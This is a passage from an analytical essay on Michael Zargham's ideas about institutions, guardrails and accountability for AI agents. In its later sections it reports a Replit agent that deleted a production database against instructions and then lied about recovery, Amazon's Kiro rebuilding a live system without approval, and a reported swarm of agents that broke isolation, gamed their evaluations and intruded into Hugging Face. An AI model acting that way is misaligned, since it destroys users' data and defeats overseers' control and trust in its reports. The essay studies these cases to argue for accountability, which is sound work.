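Every member could have skipped the calendar at any time. A lasting pattern of this kind needs no coercion because people find that returning to it suits them as long as others do the same. In the 2018 blockchain work of Zargham and colleagues, by contrast, the engineer chooses V and writes the rules to fit. The calendar's rules forbid nothing, so its stability depends on the members' habits, which have to be discovered.

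That is a good reason to do a field survey before building a formal model, as the chapter recommends. If each musician copied one other person instead of the majority of three, the equation would be x⁺ = x, and on average a fifth of the members would keep skipping the calendar indefinitely. (The system would still be Lyapunov stable, since it would stay as near the equilibrium as it started, but it wouldn't return to it.) The room, the website and the written rules are the same in both cases, so only someone who watches the musicians or asks them can tell which equation applies.

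In *Materials*, an annotated list of his work, Zargham writes that collecting field data is still very hard without reporting standards, even where computers mediate most of the activity. He and others at Metagov therefore started DAOstar, a project to develop standards with the companies that make DAO software.

### Coercion, justice and changing the rules

Whether institutions need coercion depends partly on how "institution" is defined. *Norms, Institutions, and Digital Veils of Uncertainty* (2024) reserves the word for rules that a known organization enforces with penalties set in advance, and uses "norms" for patterns that work because people share them. By that definition, the musicians have a norm, and the chapter has shown only that norms can last. On his blog, the historian Peter Turchin similarly defines institutions as systems of rules rather than recurring behaviour, because rules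 fit his theory of cultural evolution better.

This doesn't refute the chapter, which claims only that lasting patterns *can* exist without coercion, not that most institutions work that way. One good example is enough to support that. Gitcoin, for example, ended up sanctioning fake accounts. Exclusion can also be a heavy penalty, even if nobody calls it one. A musician who can't work with the calendar may have no other room to go to. In *Dangerous Protocols*, an essay from the Summer of Protocols research programme, Nadia Asparouhova defines protocols as "procedural systems of social control", which seems closer to that musician's experience.

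A stable institution may also be unjust. Suppose the founding members always take the evenings and newcomers, copying what they see, book the mornings. The pattern could recover from any number of disturbances, and the newcomers would still have the worse slots. Summer of Protocols' *The Unreasonable Sufficiency of Protocols*, though optimistic about protocols, grants that bad ones can persist long enough to do lasting damage. The equation for the calendar has a second stable state, in which nobody uses the calendar. If 60% of members skip it one week, 65% skip it the next and 72% the week after. Lyapunov's definition of stability doesn't rank the two states. Zargham's condition for legitimacy gives grounds to criticize the evening bookings, because the newcomers had no say in them, but an institution can be stable without meeting that condition.

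People can still rewrite the rules that a model holds fixed. The musicians could abolish the calendar at their next meeting, just as Gitcoin's stewards abolished the fraud tax. A generalized dynamical system can accommodate this by including the rules in its state, so that amending a rule becomes another admissible action. But the engineer then needs to know how people decide on amendments.

Many groups put that procedure in a constitution. P2P Foundation's *Cryptoeconomic Systems as Institutions with Social and Algorithmic Governance Feedback Loops* quotes a passage in which Voshmgir and Zargham call a network's software its "computational constitution", alongside the social process for making decisions. In *What Constitutes a Constitution?*, Zargham, Alston and colleagues argue that blockchain communities were drafting written constitutions without adequately understanding what constitutions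 do, and that the usual concept needs revising to fit these communities. *The Constitutions of Web3* (2024) gives two practical reasons for having a text as well as code: encoding every right and process isn't feasible, and many members can't read the code. Nabben and Zargham noted that Gitcoin had no agreed constitution and thought this made it harder for capable newcomers to get involved.

The engineer can learn from a written procedure which amendments are possible, but not which ones people will want. A survey can help if the group has amended its rules before. A new organization has no such history, but the people who design its rules still have to commit to them.

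## AI agents, guardrails and accountability

In 2023 BlockScience had to write rules for KMS-GPT, a new chatbot its engineers had built to answer staff questions from the company's documents. Nabben (2024) described the experiment in *AI as a constituted system*. An ethnographer who had studied Gitcoin with Zargham, she also did contract work for BlockScience and had suggested the chat interface.

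The firm already had a knowledge management system (KMS), a searchable database of its files, recordings and messages. On a call, Nabben told Orion Reed, who led the project, that she never used it because she found it easier to ask a colleague, and that a ChatGPT-style interface would be cool. Two days later KMS-GPT was live in the company's Slack, though it couldn't answer questions yet. Zargham was one of the four people behind it.

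### How KMS-GPT worked and failed

KMS-GPT used retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When somebody asks a question, the software converts it too, finds the closest passages and passes them to a language model along with the question. The team left the underlying OpenAI model unchanged, although Nabben sometimes writes that they trained the model on company data. Reed thought training it further would be very expensive for little gain.

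KMS-GPT ran on Reed's laptop, so it went offline when he took a train. When he asked it to expand on an answer about one of the firm's research ideas, it described its own abilities as a language model instead. A subtler problem was that its database included the company's open Slack channels, where it also posted its answers, so it could later retrieve an old answer and repeat it, right or wrong. In control engineering terms, this was a feedback loop that needed a measurement from outside. Reed and Zargham discussed letting staff mark answers with a red or green circle, which would make the search less likely to retrieve bad passages.

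No one properly raised the question of data access until after launch, when the chief operating officer asked what the team had fed into the system and whether this broke any confidentiality agreements. The team had used files unrelated to client projects, shareable recordings, open Slack channels, public code and the firm's own publications. Existing access controls had kept other data out. The firm still relied on OpenAI not to change what it stored from queries.

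The operations staff then drafted a usage policy with help from ChatGPT, which they disclosed in the policy. It encouraged people to use language models to save time, but required them to protect confidential information and cite the model where appropriate. It prohibited using KMS-GPT for client work and outside publications, because the firm would be liable for misuse. Reed also made the chatbot list up to five sources for each answer, though he warned that some could look irrelevant.

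Nabben concludes that people, rules and infrastructure are as much a part of an AI system as the model is. Her best evidence is that when KMS-GPT behaved oddly, the operations council asked Reed to explain it. This worked in a small firm with a clear chain of authority, and she expects it to be much harder across several organizations. She reports no serious harm, so it is unknown whether the arrangement would work after one. The team later planned to move the system to a permanent server and connect it to another organization's system, an idea that Zargham, Ben-Meir and Nabben developed in a 2024 piece on knowledge networks.

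### The principal behind the agent

During the experiment Zargham told colleagues that AI always has inputs, outputs, sensors and actuators, and that it pursues goals but doesn't set them. He made this into an argument about accountability in his 2025 interview with The AI Fundamentalists. It has roughly four steps:

1. An agent acts for a principal, the party that supplies its resources, limits and goals.
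2. Every AI agent has such a party. Somebody provides the computing power and access credentials and gives it a job.
3. Whoever has the authority to deploy an agent is accountable for what it does.
4. Deploying a machine therefore doesn't transfer that accountability to the machine.

Zargham's example is a polar rover from his student days. The US Army Corps of Engineers was the institutional principal, with a project lead below it and, Zargham assumes, an operator on the ice. The Corps wouldn't deploy a student project untested, so the rover first went through laboratory and field tests. It steered itself, but the operator could refuse to declare the ice safe even when the data looked fine. Zargham argues that this kind of oversight doesn't have to limit the automation.

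The first step is a definition of "agent", a word that others define differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the standard textbook view that an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A program that had escaped its owner would be an agent in that sense, and could do plenty of harm without a principal. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step, which is a factual claim. The same essay supports that claim by arguing that developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

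The third step is a moral rule, which Zargham qualifies by saying he doesn't want to be accountable for something unless he also gets the time, resources and power to make decisions about it.

Courts have begun to apply something like this rule. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, recount the case of Jake Moffatt, who followed wrong advice about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded him C$812. Legal scholars also draw on agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use it to identify likely problems with AI agents and ask how computer science could solve them. Kolt (2026) argues that agency law also points to a need for new legal and technical infrastructure.

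### Instructions and guardrails

A principal can limit an agent by telling it what to do or by making some actions impossible. Zargham calls the first a "should" and the second a "must". He argues that anything in a prompt is a "should", even if it uses the word "must", because the model may still do something else. A guardrail is a rule outside the model that checks its inputs or outputs and blocks those that break a constraint.

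Suppose a customer paid $120 and has already been refunded $80, and an AI customer-service agent proposes refunding another $60. A guardrail that caps total refunds at the purchase price blocks the payment, because only $40 is left to refund. Putting the same rule in the agent's prompt only makes the payment less likely. If the agent ignores the prompt in one of every 1,000 such cases and handles 20,000 of them a year, the shop makes about 20 excessive refunds a year.

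If an AI agent may issue at most $120 in refunds and has already issued $80, a further $60 refund is not allowed because it would bring the total to $140. A rule that checked only the latest request would allow it, because $60 is less than $120. Checking the total applies the idea of admissible actions from Zargham's blockchain work, and it requires an accurate record of the state. Two $40 refunds proposed at the same moment could also both get through if the software added each to the same $80, so it has to check and record each refund in a single step.

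Zargham contrasts guardrails with constitutional AI, which he describes as a long prompt that tells a model who it is and how to behave. This isn't quite right, because Anthropic, which developed the method, uses written principles to train the model, and they can affect its answers without appearing in the prompt. But his distinction holds, because training, like prompting, changes only how likely a response is. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the related argument that a prompt gives an agent a norm without a penalty for breaking it, and that the agent may override the norm when it gets in the way of the task.

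In 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a database with records on more than 1,200 executives. According to Medsker and Virmani, the user had explicitly told the agent not to touch production data, and a freeze on code changes was in force. The agent then falsely told the user that he couldn't restore the data. If Replit had withdrawn the agent's permission to write to that database, the agent couldn't have wiped it, even if it ignored the instruction.

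Zargham concedes that guardrails also have a limit. They are much easier to write for payments and file deletions than for promises. A rule that checks text can let through a sentence that a human applying the same rule would have stopped. The refund agent, blocked from paying $60, could still tell the customer in writing that the company will "cover the rest". A filter for dollar amounts would miss this promise, and after the Air Canada case the company might have to honour it.

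### Validation and the falling loss

A guardrail can also enforce the wrong rule perfectly, and Zargham connects this problem to a bad habit he sees in how machine learning engineers validate models. They train a model by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, then "validate" it by computing a similar number on data they held back. In systems engineering, validation means checking that a system does what people wanted from it in its real setting.

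He illustrates the difference with students learning to program a robot. On their screen, the loss is falling and training appears to be going very well, but the robot is banging into a wall. Testing on held-back data can reveal that a model has merely memorized its examples, but it wouldn't reveal the problem here, which is that the loss measures the wrong thing.

Zargham says people resist constraints that would fix such problems because the constraints make their scores worse. He calls it a theorem that a constrained system always does worse on its objective. The real theorem is weaker. If C is a smaller set of options within S, then

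min L over C ≥ min L over S

A constraint cannot improve the best achievable loss L, but may leave it unchanged. The theorem applies only to the loss being minimized, and only if training finds the true minimum.

Suppose a shop predicts its daily refund requests with a single number w. The long-run average is 2, but the few days in its records happen to average 3. Apart from a constant, the squared error on those records is (w − 3)², so the best fit is w = 3. A rule that w can't exceed 5 changes nothing. A rule that w can't exceed 2 raises the error on the records by 1, but the expected error on new days is (w − 2)² plus a constant, so the same rule lowers it by 1. Constraints that reflect real knowledge often help in this way. Zargham's practical advice to accept a worse score if a constraint stops the robot from hitting the wall is still good.

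His concern about models that drift from what they represent extends to policy. In August 2024 BlockScience (2024) and three research groups submitted comments to a US government office preparing a research plan for digital twins. A digital twin is a computer model of a real system that engineers update with measurements from it. They begin their summary by calling digital twins "useful enough to be dangerous". An operator who trusts a twin that no longer matches the system is in the same position as the students watching the screen.

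In the interview, Zargham calls his field "digital civil engineering". He points out that a sign on a bridge gives the weight it can carry, whereas a chatbot comes with a general warning to check its answers. Because he talks about sensors and actuators, his approach to AI governance could reasonably be described as cyber-physical systems engineering. However, he doesn't use that term in the interview, and he made the explicit comparison about blockchains.

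### When nobody controls the whole chain

The rover had a fairly clear chain of command. With a commercial AI agent, one company may train the model, another may build the agent, and a third may connect it to its own systems and have an employee type the request. Medsker and Virmani argue that harm can then have many causes, with no single party in control. They cite the "problem of many hands", political scientist Dennis Thompson's term for cases where so many people contributed to an outcome that nobody seems responsible.

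In practice people usually blame somebody, though it may be the wrong person. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a cloud service. It deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking anyone, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The company had a rule that two people must approve such changes, but had never extended it to AI agents.

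Zargham's principle is a better answer than Amazon's. The engineer had no real chance to stop Kiro, so more of the accountability belongs to whoever set its access and approval requirements. Medsker and Virmani similarly hold developers responsible for training objectives and initial permissions, and deployers for the access they grant in live systems. Neither account settles how to divide responsibility when developers and deployers both make mistakes.

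A human supervisor doesn't automatically solve the problem. Medsker and Virmani say that supervisors need to know why an agent proposes an action and whether it can be undone, that they need time to think, and that the system must enforce their refusals. A rover travelling at about five kilometres an hour leaves time for this, but someone who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day will probably start clicking "yes" without considering each one. Zargham has worked on a version of this problem in "Attention in Governance", a paper written with Nabben and others that treats attention as a scarce resource. BlockScience announced the paper in November 2025.

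*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) assumes that accountability requires at least one identifiable party who was sufficiently involved in causing an outcome and knew enough about it. Within its formal model, it proves that such a party is not guaranteed to exist once AI agents' autonomy passes a certain threshold.

This doesn't refute Zargham, because he bases accountability on authority. Someone who keeps a tiger can be answerable for a particular attack without having caused or foreseen it. But the proof makes his condition harder to satisfy. If nobody can know enough about a system to control it, the only meaningful authority left is the authority not to deploy it. Zargham expects managers to use that authority, for example by delaying a launch for two weeks or running the old system alongside the new one.

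### Machines that answer for themselves

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that an AI system can itself be accountable if it is strongly enough committed to the relevant norms. His test is whether the system can change its strategy when its internal limits change, so that it keeps doing as well as its resources allow. For instance, an agent that lost half its memory during a task would need to switch to a method that still served the norm. Researchers could test for this without settling whether the system has beliefs. He doesn't claim that current systems pass, and describes them as not clearly competent enough.

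Even if an agent did pass, its deployer would still be responsible. An employee can be accountable for a mistake while the employer remains liable for it, and an agent with no money can't repay a customer. Zargham's argument requires only that principals can't get rid of their accountability, not that machines could never have any.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes, more modestly, that agents should be able to account for their actions and demand accounts from others. This would help a principal find out what happened, provided the accounts are true. Because the Replit agent made a false statement about recovery, it seems wise to rely on logs that the system records as it acts, which Medsker and Virmani also recommend.

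### Populations of agents

A clear principal is not enough to keep a large group of agents under control. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents in internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorized way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organized efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information about the tests.

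OpenAI was plainly the principal, but knowing that didn't prevent the incident. The incident also exposes a weakness in guardrails. Medsker and Virmani write that an agent can't override a constraint enforced at the infrastructure level. Isolation was presumably meant to be such a constraint, but the engineers had overlooked a channel. On an ordinary network, unlike a blockchain, nobody has a complete list of what an agent can do, so the set of admissible actions may be larger than its designers think.

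Zargham's claim that AI doesn't set its own goals also looks less reassuring. The agents may have focused on the evaluation system only to get better results, but no one had asked them to, and they obtained access that nobody had given them. Zargham says only that whoever supplies an agent's resources is "up to a point" deploying it, and he doesn't discuss catastrophic risk in the interview.

Törnberg concludes that populations of agents need institutions of their own, with rules for authority, criticism and correction. He still wants identifiable human or organizational operators to be accountable, so his conclusion adds to Zargham's argument more than it opposes it. Zargham's work on institutions is also consistent with that conclusion, since it allows for lasting patterns to emerge without anyone enforcing them.

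It also complicates one of his favourite engineering lessons, that people can build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Suppose three agents check each payment and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of the bad payments, but if they run on the same model and have the same blind spot, they may all miss the same 10%. Törnberg warns that agents sharing models and training data can easily agree on a mistake.

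### Word calculators that make decisions

Zargham calls a language model by itself a "high dimensional word calculator", which predicts the next piece of text. An agent is a larger system that also has tools, data and guardrails, and keeps acting until it reaches some end state. That distinction is still useful in late 2026, because Kiro couldn't have deleted anything without access to a live system, and Amazon could have withheld that access without changing the model.

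However, the label is misleading about the model's contribution. Although the language model is only one component, in many current agents it supplies most of g, the part of Zargham's control equations that selects the next action.

He also said in 2025 that he was sceptical of language models making decisions at all. He thought they were best at resolving mismatches, such as turning a request in ordinary language into the format another program needs. This is out of date as a description of what AI can do. Törnberg reports that agents now formulate hypotheses, conduct analyses, write papers and operate scientific instruments, all of which involve a long series of decisions.

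Zargham's scepticism is more convincing as advice about what to delegate. Kiro's deletion of the live system was also a decision, and a person should have had to approve it. Zargham says he uses a language model like a graduate student, asking it about subjects he knows well enough to tell when it is wrong. Fewer people will be able to work that way as agents take on tasks their users can't judge.
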